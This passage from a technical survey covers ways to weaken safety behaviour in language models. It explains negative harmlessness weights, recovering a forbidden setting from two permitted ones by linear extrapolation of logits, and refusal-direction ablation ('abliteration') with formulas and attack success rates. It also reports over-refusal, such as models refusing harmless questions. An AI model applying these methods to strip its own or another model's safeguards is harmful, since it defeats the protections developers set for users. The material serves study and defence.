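A rough calculation shows why large negative weights are so much worse. Suppose a model's output curves steadily, with curvature k, as its parameters move in a straight line from the helpful model to the harmless one. The merged model then misses the blended output by

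k · w(w − 1) / 2

The size of this error is k/8 for an even mixture (w = 0.5), k at w = −1 (8 times larger), and 3k at w = −2 (24 times larger). These figures assume constant curvature, which real networks don't have, but the pattern fits an experiment in which merging worked at −1 and failed at −2.

Other researchers have found similar limits when extrapolating parameters beyond those of their trained models. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extrapolated the change that training had made to a model's parameters. Moderate extrapolation improved performance on a mathematics competition, but going further made it worse. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) tested extrapolation in a generator of driving scenarios. Extrapolating directly between two models became unstable soon after the weight left the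 range from 0 to 1, while adding multiples of the learned changes was more stable.

Liang and colleagues also add learned changes to a starting model, and their method handles moderate negative coefficients. They subtract the harmful model's parameters from the harmless model's, multiply the difference by a coefficient and add it to the base model. On Llama 3.1 8B, they varied the coefficients for helpfulness and harmlessness from −1 to 1, and both scores moved smoothly in the expected directions. Changing the coefficients takes seconds and doesn't require a GPU. Merging therefore works less well than logit arithmetic for extreme reversals, but it may be enough for mild ones.

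### Models that take the weight as an input

Developers of newer steerable models train a single network to respond to the weight itself, which avoids running several networks. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, put the weights before the user's prompt as text. They train the model on many combinations of weights and reward it for matching its behavior to each. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses a plain sentence to give the weights, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."

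Steering by weight can work well within the trained range. He and colleagues tested four random groups of settings unseen in training, and in every group the settings ranked in the same order by weight as by score. But training included the two extremes, so all of these settings lay between ones the model had seen. They define a valid weight as zero or positive, and note that extrapolation has no meaning under that definition.

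A negative weight is then unfamiliar text to the model. The model might ignore the minus sign, treat the number as zero or follow it as written, and no formula predicts which. In multi-objective decoding, by contrast, the formula defines what a weight of −1 does, even if no one has tried it.

The system of Karouzos and Aletras lies between the two. It adds a small set of extra parameters, known as an adapter, for each objective and mixes the adapters according to the weights:

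parameters at w = starting parameters + (1−w) · helpfulness adapter + w · harmlessness adapter

The software can compute the model's parameters for any harmlessness weight w, but the researchers trained and tested the model only with w from 0 to 1. Its behavior at negative weights is hard to predict because they require extrapolating the parameters, which can fail abruptly. Both adapters also learn from both objectives, so subtracting the harmlessness adapter wouldn't subtract only harmlessness.

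One of their tests shows how much the control depends on training. They retrained the model with the same range of mixtures but always rewarded an even balance of the two objectives. Moving the control from one end to the other then changed the harmlessness score by 0.11 points instead of 1.98. The control had worked only because training paired each setting with its own reward, and training included no negative settings.

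This uncertainty offers little protection once someone has the model's weights. They can run the model at full and at zero harmlessness and subtract one set of logits from the other, without needing a second model. The control in the emulated disalignment study did the same subtraction with two prompts.

### Who can enforce a minimum

A provider that runs the model on its own servers can enforce a minimum weight because users don't have access to the code that applies it. If the minimum is 0.3 and a user asks for −1, the service substitutes 0.3 before it combines the logits.

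If the model receives its harmlessness weight as text, a user could type "Be 0% harmless" in an ordinary message, after the provider's sentence setting a higher value, and the model might follow the user's instruction. The provider would also need to train the model to ignore such instructions from users or filter them out.

None of this applies to a downloaded model, where the minimum is a line of code that the user can delete. A warning in the documentation may still prevent accidents, but it can't stop anyone who wants a lower setting.

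A developer can instead publish a model with the objective weights already fixed. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the developer chooses the weights before training, and the finished model has no control for adjusting them. Karouzos and Aletras note that their adapters can also be merged permanently into the model at one setting.

Publishing two such merged versions would undo much of the benefit. The merged parameters move along a straight line as w changes, so a user could subtract one version from the other to find the line's direction, then follow it to any setting of w. Someone with only one merged version and the starting model can scale or reverse the whole change between them, but can't easily separate its helpful part from its harmless part. "Defences and release decisions" covers methods for protecting released weights.

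### Two settings reveal all the others

Even a provider that controls the software can lose control of the minimum by showing too much of the output. In multi-objective decoding with two models, the blended logits are

z(w) = (1−w) · helpful logits + w · harmless logits

This is a straight line in w, and two points determine a line. If a user can see the logits at two permitted settings, a and b, they can compute them at any other setting c:

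z(c) = z(a) + [(c − a) / (b − a)] · [z(b) − z(a)]

Suppose a service permits harmlessness weights from 0.5 to 1. To get the logits for −1, the user requests the output at both ends of the range for the same text and computes

z(−1) = 4 · z(0.5) − 3 · z(1)

Substituting the definition of z gives twice the helpful logits minus the harmless logits, which is the setting the service does not offer. Log probabilities work equally well because they differ from logits only by a constant.

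The three-token example confirms this. At λ = 0.5 the probabilities of refusing, complying and doing something else were 0.60, 0.22 and 0.17, and at λ = 1 they were 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. These two sets are enough to calculate the probabilities in the earlier table for λ = −1, without any information from the base model. Raising each number in the first set to the fourth power, dividing by the cube of its counterpart in the second and rescaling so the results sum to 1 gives 0.01, 0.73 and 0.26.

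As with emulated disalignment, the user needs the full distribution over tokens at every step and must be able to make the service continue from a chosen token. A narrow range of settings can help the provider, but only if the published numbers are imprecise. If the service permits only 0.9 to 1, for example, the formula becomes 20 · z(0.9) − 19 · z(1), which multiplies any rounding error by about 20. If one of the two models is public, the user already has one point on the line and needs only one setting from the service.

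If a model takes its harmlessness weight as an input, its logits don't vary linearly with that weight, so extrapolating from two permitted settings wouldn't recover the exact logits of a forbidden one. It would still amplify whatever differs between the permitted settings. A provider that offers any such control is safest returning only text, not logits.

### Adjustable filters in commercial services

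Commercial services let customers adjust safety, but their documented controls adjust filters around the model. Developers use Google's models through the Gemini API, for which *Safety settings* lists five adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters. For each category, a developer can block content with a low, medium or high estimated probability of being unsafe, or switch the filter off. The filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, always stay on.

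Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, written for app developers, describes the fixed layer more broadly. It lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples of harms against which nobody can modify or disable the protections.

Unlike a harmlessness weight, these settings control filters that, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*, act as a barrier and do not directly influence the model's behavior. Switching a filter off lets through whatever the model would have written anyway, including its refusals. The settings go no lower than "off", and removing a barrier can't make the model prefer harm. The worst available setting is therefore the model as Google trained it, with the fixed protections still in place.

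Microsoft gives customers less freedom to remove its filters. *Configure content filters*, which covers the older version of Microsoft's AI portal, describes filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. By default, they block content of medium or high severity. Any customer can make them stricter or loosen them to block only high-severity content, but needs approval to turn them partly or fully off. Only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and according to the page, Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers.

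A minimum can also be trained into the model. Anthropic trains Claude mainly to exercise judgment, but its constitution for the model keeps a set of "hard constraints" on high-stakes behaviors that Claude should never engage in. These constraints limit the model's behavior rather than filter its output. Users of a hosted service can't edit them out, although trained behavior is less certain than a check in the provider's code.

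### The case for user control

Safety training can make a model refuse questions that carry no risk. Liang and colleagues measured this with TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that rarely call for a refusal. Two earlier methods of balancing helpfulness and harmlessness produced models that refused 19 and 21 percent of the questions. Their own method reduced the rate to 10 percent. When they used a different training algorithm in their method, the harmlessness score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3.25 to 5.93, but the model refused 70 percent of the questions, which would give a user good reason to turn harmlessness down.

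Loosening the filters can't solve this problem, because the refusals come from the model. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, a complaint on Microsoft's support forum, Mujtaba (2026) reported refusals of requests about booking medical appointments and running a job portal, even with the violence and self-harm filters at their least restrictive standard setting. This is one customer's account, and the cause isn't certain, but trained refusals would explain it.

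People also disagree about where the balance should lie. He and colleagues object that most models reflect a single average preference the developer chose for everyone. For example, a developer writing video game dialogue may, as Google notes, loosen Google's filters to allow more dangerous content than the makers of other apps would accept. A single balance will be too strict for that developer or too loose for someone else.

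These arguments support lowering the weight, but none requires making it negative. An overcautious model needs less emphasis on harmlessness, and a novelist with a violent plot doesn't need a model steered toward harm in every answer. Liang and colleagues suggest that negative values are particularly useful for neutral qualities such as verbosity, which some users want more of and others less. Auditors have a better reason to use negative harmlessness weights, because reversing the weight can expose rare failures, but they can usually run the models themselves. A provider could therefore withhold negative harmlessness weights from the public with little effect on ordinary users.

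Choosing a minimum above zero is harder because a single harmlessness weight covers every kind of harm. A weight low enough to permit violent fiction may also permit instructions for violence. Google avoids some of this problem by using separate settings for each category of harm and fixed protections for the worst harms.

Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful output before deployment and restricting them where necessary. Testing only the lowest permitted harmlessness weight wouldn't be enough. On their marketing question, the harmlessness score was 10.6 with all the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with an even balance and 7.8 with none, so the even balance produced the response scored as most harmful.

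## Removing the refusal direction from activations

Directional ablation needs only the aligned model, whereas the methods described so far combine the outputs of several models or use a control that the developer built in. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that the activations of chat models differ between harmful and harmless requests along a direction that strongly affects refusal. When they set the activations along that direction to zero, the models stopped refusing harmful requests. When they increased the activations along it, the models refused harmless requests. Other researchers have since reproduced the basic effect, but many dispute the claim in the paper's title that a single direction is responsible.

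### Computing the direction

Chat software wraps each request in a template, which adds markers to show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Arditi and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the markers after the request, where the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer. For a given layer and marker, they averaged the activations over the harmful requests and over the harmless ones, then subtracted:

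r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

This vector is called the difference in means. Its direction shows how the two groups differ on average, and its length shows how far apart their averages are. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a unit vector in the same direction.

Averaging activations over many harmful requests cancels most of what distinguishes one request from another, such as its topic. Subtracting the average for harmless requests leaves whatever differs consistently between the two groups, which could be a decision to refuse, a sign that the request is dangerous, or a difference in how the two sets of requests were written.

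### Adding, subtracting and setting to zero

The paper uses the vector in two ways:

activation addition: x′ = x + r

directional ablation: x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

In the second formula, r̂ᵀx is a single number, the component of the activation x along r̂. The formula multiplies this number by r̂ to get a vector, then subtracts that vector from x. Addition and ablation both apply to every token, but addition changes activations at one layer, while ablation changes them at every layer, after both the attention and the MLP step.

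Suppose the residual stream had only two entries, with an average of (5, 5) on harmful requests and (2, 1) on harmless ones. The difference r is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The component along r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 for the average harmful request and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 for the average harmless one.

| | Harmful request | Component | Harmless request | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
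| Unchanged | (5, 5) | 7 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| r added | (8, 9) | 12 | (5, 5) | 7 |
| r subtracted | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, −3) | −3 |
| r̂ ablated | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Subtracting r shifts every activation by the same amount. This moves the harmful request to where the harmless one started, but it also moves the harmless request past zero to −3. Subtracting r twice would move the harmful request to −3 as well. Ablation removes each activation's entire component along r, so both requests end at exactly zero and ablating again has no further effect.

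In this example, the two requests end at the same point because they differed only along r̂. In a real model, they would still differ along thousands of other dimensions, so the model can answer the question it was asked. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation disturbed the prediction of ordinary text less than methods that add a vector.

### The same edit in the weights

Each attention or MLP step adds the output of a matrix W to the residual stream, which starts as the token's numerical code, or embedding. If t is the input to that matrix, the step changes the stream from x to x + Wt. Ablating after the step gives

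x + Wt − r̂r̂ᵀ(x + Wt) = (x − r̂r̂ᵀx) + (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)t

If x already has no component along r̂, the first bracket is x. Ablating the stream after the step then has the same effect as replacing W with W − r̂r̂ᵀW beforehand. Making the same change to the embeddings ensures that the stream starts with no component along r̂, so the argument holds at the first step and then at each later one.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the ablated stream is (0.8, −0.6) and a layer adds (1, 2). The sum is (1.8, 1.4), whose component along r̂ is 2.2, and ablating that component leaves (0.48, −0.36). With the edited matrix, the layer would add (−0.32, 0.24) instead, which gives the same result without a separate ablation step.

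The equivalence requires editing every matrix and constant term that writes to the stream, since a single unedited one could restore the component. The edited model then computes exactly what the original would compute with ablation at run time, so any success rate measured for one also applies to the other. Arditi and colleagues estimate that editing a 70-billion-parameter model this way costs less than $5 in computing. This permanent edit is commonly called abliteration.

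### Tests on 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Some developers had aligned their models by fine-tuning on example answers and others by training on preferences, so the result does not depend on one training method.

The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection covering ten categories, including fraud, malware and disinformation. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all. Ablating one direction per model sharply reduced refusals and produced answers that Llama Guard 2 classified as unsafe. With 100 requests, the standard error of each rate is at most 5 percentage points.

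Some answers were harmless even though the edited models had not refused. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama 3 70B explained that it is round. The edited Gemma 7B answered a request for a bomb tutorial with what amounted to a recipe for a bath bomb.

In the reverse test, the researchers added r to the activations on 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga and replied that yoga could be dangerous.

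The ablation and addition tests suggest that these models need the direction to refuse and that adding it is enough to cause a refusal, but neither test establishes what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, or have no simple meaning. The yoga answer is consistent with either refusal or harm, because the model both refused and described a harmless activity as harmful.

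A further experiment suggests that some prompt attacks also act on the refusal direction. An adversarial suffix is a string of text, usually meaningless to a reader, that makes a model answer a harmful request when added to the end of the request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such suffix reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length had little effect. The parts of the attention mechanism that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The experiment covered only one suffix and one model.

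### HarmBench and the system prompt

Arditi and colleagues also ran the edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test for comparing attacks, and used its classifier to judge the responses. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The last column gives results for GCG, a comparison attack that searches for a new adversarial suffix for every request.

| | Unedited | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt | GCG |
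|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 | not reported |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's request. It made a large difference to the edited Llama 2 models and little to the Qwen ones. Someone who has the weights can leave it out, so the third column better represents what they could achieve. The missing instructions don't fully explain the higher rates in that column, because the unedited models still refused nearly everything in the JailbreakBench test, whose templates also had no system prompt.

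The difference between Llama 2 and Qwen does not seem to come mainly from the wording of their default system prompts. Llama 2's prompt includes instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. But when Arditi and colleagues gave Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, the success rate fell only from 79.2 to 75.5 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 84.3 to 78.0 percent for the 14-billion-parameter one. Across 12 different system prompts, success averaged 30.0 percent for Llama 2 7B (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7 percent for Qwen 7B (standard deviation 5.9 points). They conclude that Llama 2 may respond more strongly to system instructions in general.

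A model can also refuse because an instruction tells it to, and ablation may not affect that kind of refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. Removing the safety-related direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests even when the prompt told the model to decline them, but had much less effect when the prompt told the model to refuse every request. Instructed refusal therefore seems to depend at least partly on other directions. This may explain how a system prompt restored refusals in Llama 2, although the instruction to decline harmful requests did not restore them in the two newer models.

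### Why zero is not a neutral value

Directional ablation treats a component of zero as the absence of refusal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that this is not guaranteed, because typical activations can lie far from zero and a model may normally show some degree of a behavior. In the two-dimensional example, a typical harmless request has a component of 2, so ablation leaves both requests 2 units below the level at which the model normally answers.

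Their alternative measures the component from the harmless average instead of from zero. In mathematics, a linear function has no constant term and an affine function may have one, hence the title. If μ is the average activation on harmless requests and c is the chosen level of refusal, the edit is

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx + r̂r̂ᵀμ + c · r

Both requests in the example move to (2, 1), the harmless average, when c = 0 and to (5, 5), the harmful average, when c = 1. Activation addition alone can't move both to the same point, because its result depends on how much of the component each request started with.

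Marshall and colleagues tested the affine edit on ten open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B, and found that it controlled refusal more consistently than addition did. Control was still imperfect, possibly because the vectors were slightly wrong or because some information about refusal remained after the edit. A more sophisticated erasure method did not help and in many cases made control worse.

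Directional ablation and the affine edit differed most clearly on a model based on RWKV, a recurrent design that carries a running memory through the text instead of using a transformer's attention. Ablation reduced the model's output to digits and fragments of words, while the affine edit produced fluent text. Both methods rely on the difference in means, so ablation probably failed because of where it placed the activations, not because the model lacked a refusal direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) transferred a transformer's refusal direction to Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention, by rotating one model's activation space to match the other's. The direction still controlled refusal, which also suggests that such directions are not limited to transformers.

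The affine account is consistent with the claim of a single direction, because it also uses only one. It corrects the point along that direction at which refusal is absent. Setting the component along that direction to zero may have worked in the 13 transformers because their averages on harmless prompts happened to lie close enough to zero. Marshall and colleagues found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in the RWKV model than in Llama 2.

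### Several directions that each control refusal

The difference in means is only one way to find a refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions that cause refusals when added, and that remove refusals when ablated while leaving responses to harmless requests nearly unchanged.

They found whole regions of directions that met these conditions, which they call concept cones. Each cone consists of every direction that can be made by combining a few perpendicular directions with non-negative weights. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions. To check the cones, they drew 256 directions from each and ablated them separately. More of these directions worked poorly in higher-dimensional cones, especially in smaller models.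 Larger models may have more room for separate directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

A cone of refusal directions doesn't by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Two perpendicular directions might affect the same mechanism at different points. Removing one doesn't immediately change the component along the other, but later layers compute their output from the edited activations, so that component can change there. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means. Ablating either direction weakened the component along the other in later layers.

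They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that ablating either of two directions leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that affected refusal, although each was generally less effective than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together steadily raised the attack success rate. With four or more, the rate was higher than with the difference in means. Combining several differences in means from different layers brought no improvement.

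This is the best evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism, but the combined test covered only one small model. The search also used target responses that the researchers had produced by adding or ablating the difference in means, so it looked for other ways to cause the same behavior. A model may use a different number of directions when it refuses normally. Prompts can affect at least one of the directions found, since an adversarial suffix trained partly to suppress an independent direction succeeded 36 percent of the time.

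Other multi-direction methods find less scattered directions. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reports that the directions it found were mostly similar to one another and closely aligned with the difference in means. The paper interprets refusal as a curved region that several related directions describe better than one. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) repeats the cone search on the newer Qwen3 models to compare it with a faster method.

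Wang and colleagues measured how many directions are needed for control by increasing the number from one to five and looking for the point where adding more stopped helping. For safety refusals, one direction was almost enough, and the others added little. Different ways of calculating that one direction gave different vectors that worked about equally well.

These results are compatible with the cones, because one direction can be enough to disable refusal even in a model that has many such directions. Similarly, opening any one of several switches wired in series turns off a lamp.

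Refusal may be low-dimensional because of how developers train it. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared the activations behind refusals with the changes in activations caused by training on refusals. The two had matching average directions and were concentrated in a similarly small number of dimensions. This fits the earlier finding that Llama 2 opened 96.1 percent of its refusals with one of two phrases. More varied refusals can make ablation less effective (this defense is discussed in "Defences and release decisions").

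### Recognizing harm and refusing

The harmful requests used to calculate r differ from the harmless ones in two ways: they are dangerous, and the model refuses them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused.

At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's markers, the activations grouped by whether the model refused, so those same requests resembled harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues took their direction from tokens after the request, which supports calling it a refusal direction.

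Zhao, Huang and colleagues then tested whether the two directions have different effects. They gave models a harmless request followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the models had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Without the extra question, adding either direction could make models refuse harmless requests.

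The required answer format may make this separation look cleaner than it is. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, adding the refusal direction without that format sometimes makes the model ignore the question and decline to answer, but sometimes the model still answers with something like "No".

Later studies support the separation but find exceptions. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33 percent of Qwen2.5 14B's answers and 23 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's. Of the four models compared, refusal depended specifically on harm in two and on broader moral content in one. The result for the fourth was unclear.

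*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in a multilingual model, the signal for harm appeared in the middle layers and was similar across English and several Indian languages. The change that produced a refusal came in later layers and followed a different direction. A model can therefore detect harm about equally well in two languages and still refuse more often in one.

The distinction between harmfulness and refusal also explains how two seemingly contradictory findings about adversarial suffixes can both be true. Arditi and colleagues saw a suffix suppress the refusal direction, but they cite an earlier study in which suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in some other jailbreaks and in models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The models refused less, but their activations still distinguished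 harmful requests from harmless ones. *HARC* (2026) proposes training that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. They may lack the information or ability to answer, or the question may assume that they have a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, first released in February 2026, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues calculated a separate difference in means for each of 11 kinds of refusal, using Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

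The directions for different kinds of refusal were clearly different. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of vague or impossible requests.

Directions with such moderate similarities can still share a large component. Suppose each direction consists of a common part and a part specific to one kind of refusal, and any two directions have a similarity of 0.5. Each direction then has a similarity of about 0.71 with the common part. Averaging all 11 cancels most of the specific parts, so the average has a similarity of about 0.96 with the common part.

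Consistent with this, Joad and colleagues ablated a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal and removed 87 percent of the refusals in Qwen, 70 percent in Llama and 81 percent in Gemma. They also analyzed Gemma and Llama with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. A small core of features was active across different kinds of refusal, while a larger number were active in only one or a few.

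Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more often, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. But at the strength reported for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92 percent of both harmful and harmless requests, so any differences between directions would be hard to see.

The wording of the refusals varied with the prompts used to derive the direction. Directions from questions that treated the model as human led it to mention that it was not human, while directions from incomplete requests led it to briefly express confusion.

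Although refusals share a component, some are harder to remove than others. After Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of vague, impossible or humanizing requests. This agrees with the finding that ablating the safety direction has little effect on instructed refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared 213 closely matched sets of prompts and found that knowledge and safety refusals shared a dominant direction, but representations learned from safety refusals applied better to knowledge refusals than the other way around. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that mistaken refusals of harmless requests involve more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones.

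Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that even five directions are not enough to control refusal in general. This result may be partly due to their method. They calculated the safety directions from harmful and harmless requests, but the general directions from finished responses that either refused or complied. In Llama, ablating the general directions failed even on ordinary harmful requests, although ablating a single direction calculated from requests worked on them. The general directions may therefore represent the text of a refusal rather than the process that leads to one.

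### When refusal becomes deflection

A model that stops refusing may change the subject or comment on the request instead of answering it. Khindkar and Povarova (November 2026) counted such responses as deflections in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*. They tested Gemma 2 9B on harmful requests and on questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. They used a sparse autoencoder to remove 250 features associated with one kind of prompt at a time, then had another language model classify the responses.

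| | Refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, unmodified | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, middle-layer ablation | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Harmful requests, late-layer ablation | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Questions about the model, unmodified | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Questions about the model, middle-layer ablation | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Questions about the model, late-layer ablation | 50% | 40% | 10% |

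Khindkar and Povarova conclude that ablation often turns refusal into deflection. Their middle-layer results support this for questions about the model, where 15 of the 25 percentage points lost from refusal went to deflection, but not for harmful requests, where only 5 of 30 did. Deflection accounted for most of the change on harmful requests only in the late layer. Each row covers 20 prompts, so 5 points represent a single response.

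The result is compatible with the high success rates on HarmBench. Removing a set of features at one layer is evidently a weaker intervention than ablating the refusal direction at every layer. HarmBench's classifier also checks for harmful content, so a deflection should not count as a success.

Deflection is a bigger problem for studies that only count refusal phrases. In the middle-layer test on questions about the model, refusals fell from 100 to 35 percent according to a phrase-based classifier, but only 10 percent of all responses neither refused nor deflected, so most of the apparent drop came from responses that still avoided the question in different words.

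In a second experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful content while the model responded to questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80 percent of the time, but its use of terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size did not have this effect. The list of terms included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals. The result still supports Joad and colleagues' finding that different directions affect the wording of a refusal.

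### Where the results conflict

Most of these papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. A model can have many directions that affect refusal, even if removing just one is enough to stop it from refusing. It can also have separate directions for wording the refusal or representing harm. But some of the results, as stated, contradict each other.

Studies conflict on how well ablating a single safety direction works. Joad and colleagues report that ablating their main safety direction, the one closest to the original refusal direction, removed only 12.5 percent of refusals in Qwen 7B, 14.1 percent in Llama 3 8B and 1.8 percent in Gemma 2 9B. The first two models were among the 13 in the original study, where ablation was effective. The new test set mixed different kinds of refusal, which would lower the figures, but probably not by this much. The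 low figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that ablating the safety direction made refusals of safety-related requests collapse. Joad and colleagues calculated each direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests instead of 128 of each, so a less accurate direction may be part of the explanation.

Studies also disagree somewhat about whether removing more directions helps. Wang and colleagues found almost no benefit for safety refusals, while Wollschläger and colleagues found a steady one. The two studies used different models and ways of finding directions, and the benefit Wollschläger and colleagues found came from combining directions that were each weaker than the difference-in-means direction. A direct test would apply both methods to the same model.

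*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) conflicts most sharply with the original claim, at least for the models it tested. It reports that no intervention it tried could remove refusal without comparable damage to harmless responses. It also compared refused with answered requests while holding harmfulness constant, and the resulting direction predicted the model's decision only slightly better than chance. This weak prediction does not by itself contradict the original claim, because the original method uses the difference between harmful and harmless requests, which this comparison excludes. The original claim is best supported for the chat models in which researchers have shown the effect, and it may not hold for every model that refuses.

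## How completely refusal is removed and what else changes

Editing refusal out of a model usually leaves some refusals behind. How many depends on the model, possibly because newer safety training is harder to remove. The developer of a recent editing method reported that removing a refusal direction increasingly fails on the latest models, while the new method still works on them. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, independently tested whether refusal is getting harder to remove and found no uniform trend.

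### Five pairs of older and newer models

Young compared an older and a newer model, each with 22 to 32 billion parameters, from each of four open-weight families, and added a pair of smaller Qwen models. The releases in each pair came out 9 to 23 months apart. Young edited every model with at least three direction-based methods and one optimization-based method, which adjusts the weights without first estimating a direction. The edited models answered 972 held-out harmful requests, and WildGuard, a model trained to detect refusals and harmful content, labeled the responses.

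Percentage of harmful requests refused, older release → newer release:

| Pair | Unedited | Direction-based edits (average) | Optimization-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 77 → 90 | 31 → 42 | 6 → 40 |
| Gemma | 88 → 89 | 61 → 66 | 27 → 1 |
| OLMo | 83 → 84 | 21 → 58 | 13 → 11 |
| Mistral Small | 56 → 74 | 14 → 13 | 5 → 4 |
| Small Qwen pair | 72 → 88 | 25 → 42 | 5 → 19 |

After direction-based edits, the difference in retained refusal between a model's newer and older releases ranged from 1 point lower in the newer release (Mistral Small) to 37 points higher (OLMo). After the optimization-based edit, it ranged from 26 points lower (Gemma) to 34 points higher (Qwen).

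The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best. The two unedited models refused almost equally often, direction-based edits worked much less well on the newer one, and the optimization-based edit worked on both. The Qwen pair shows nearly the reverse, with the newer model's advantage largest against the optimization-based edit. Young predicted that the newer model would keep more refusal after every method, but this was not true of any of the four main pairs.

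Some of the differences existed before editing. The newer Mistral model refused 18 points more than its predecessor before editing and about 1 point less after direction-based edits, so the edits removed more refusal from the newer model. In the main Qwen pair, subtracting the starting difference turns an 11-point increase into a decrease of about 2 points. The same adjustment changes little for Gemma and OLMo.

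The results also depend on the choice of test requests. Young took 772 from public collections and 200 from a self-compiled collection of malicious-code requests. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one on the code requests but 7 points less on the public ones, so the small overall increase for Gemma came entirely from the code requests.

Differences in model design can also look like stronger safety training. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which restores part of an ablated direction. When Young corrected one direction-based method for this, refusal fell in all four models, by 3 to 20 points. But with the corrected method, the remaining refusal was still 57 points higher in the newer OLMo model than in the older one, so the rescaling does not explain the gap between them.

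### What a fixed budget and single runs leave uncertain

This kind of editing software tries many variants of an edit and keeps the best one. Young gave each search 100 tries and accepted only edits that barely changed the model's first-token probabilities on harmless requests. The refusal rates therefore reflect a fixed amount of search effort, and a more determined attacker could lower them further.

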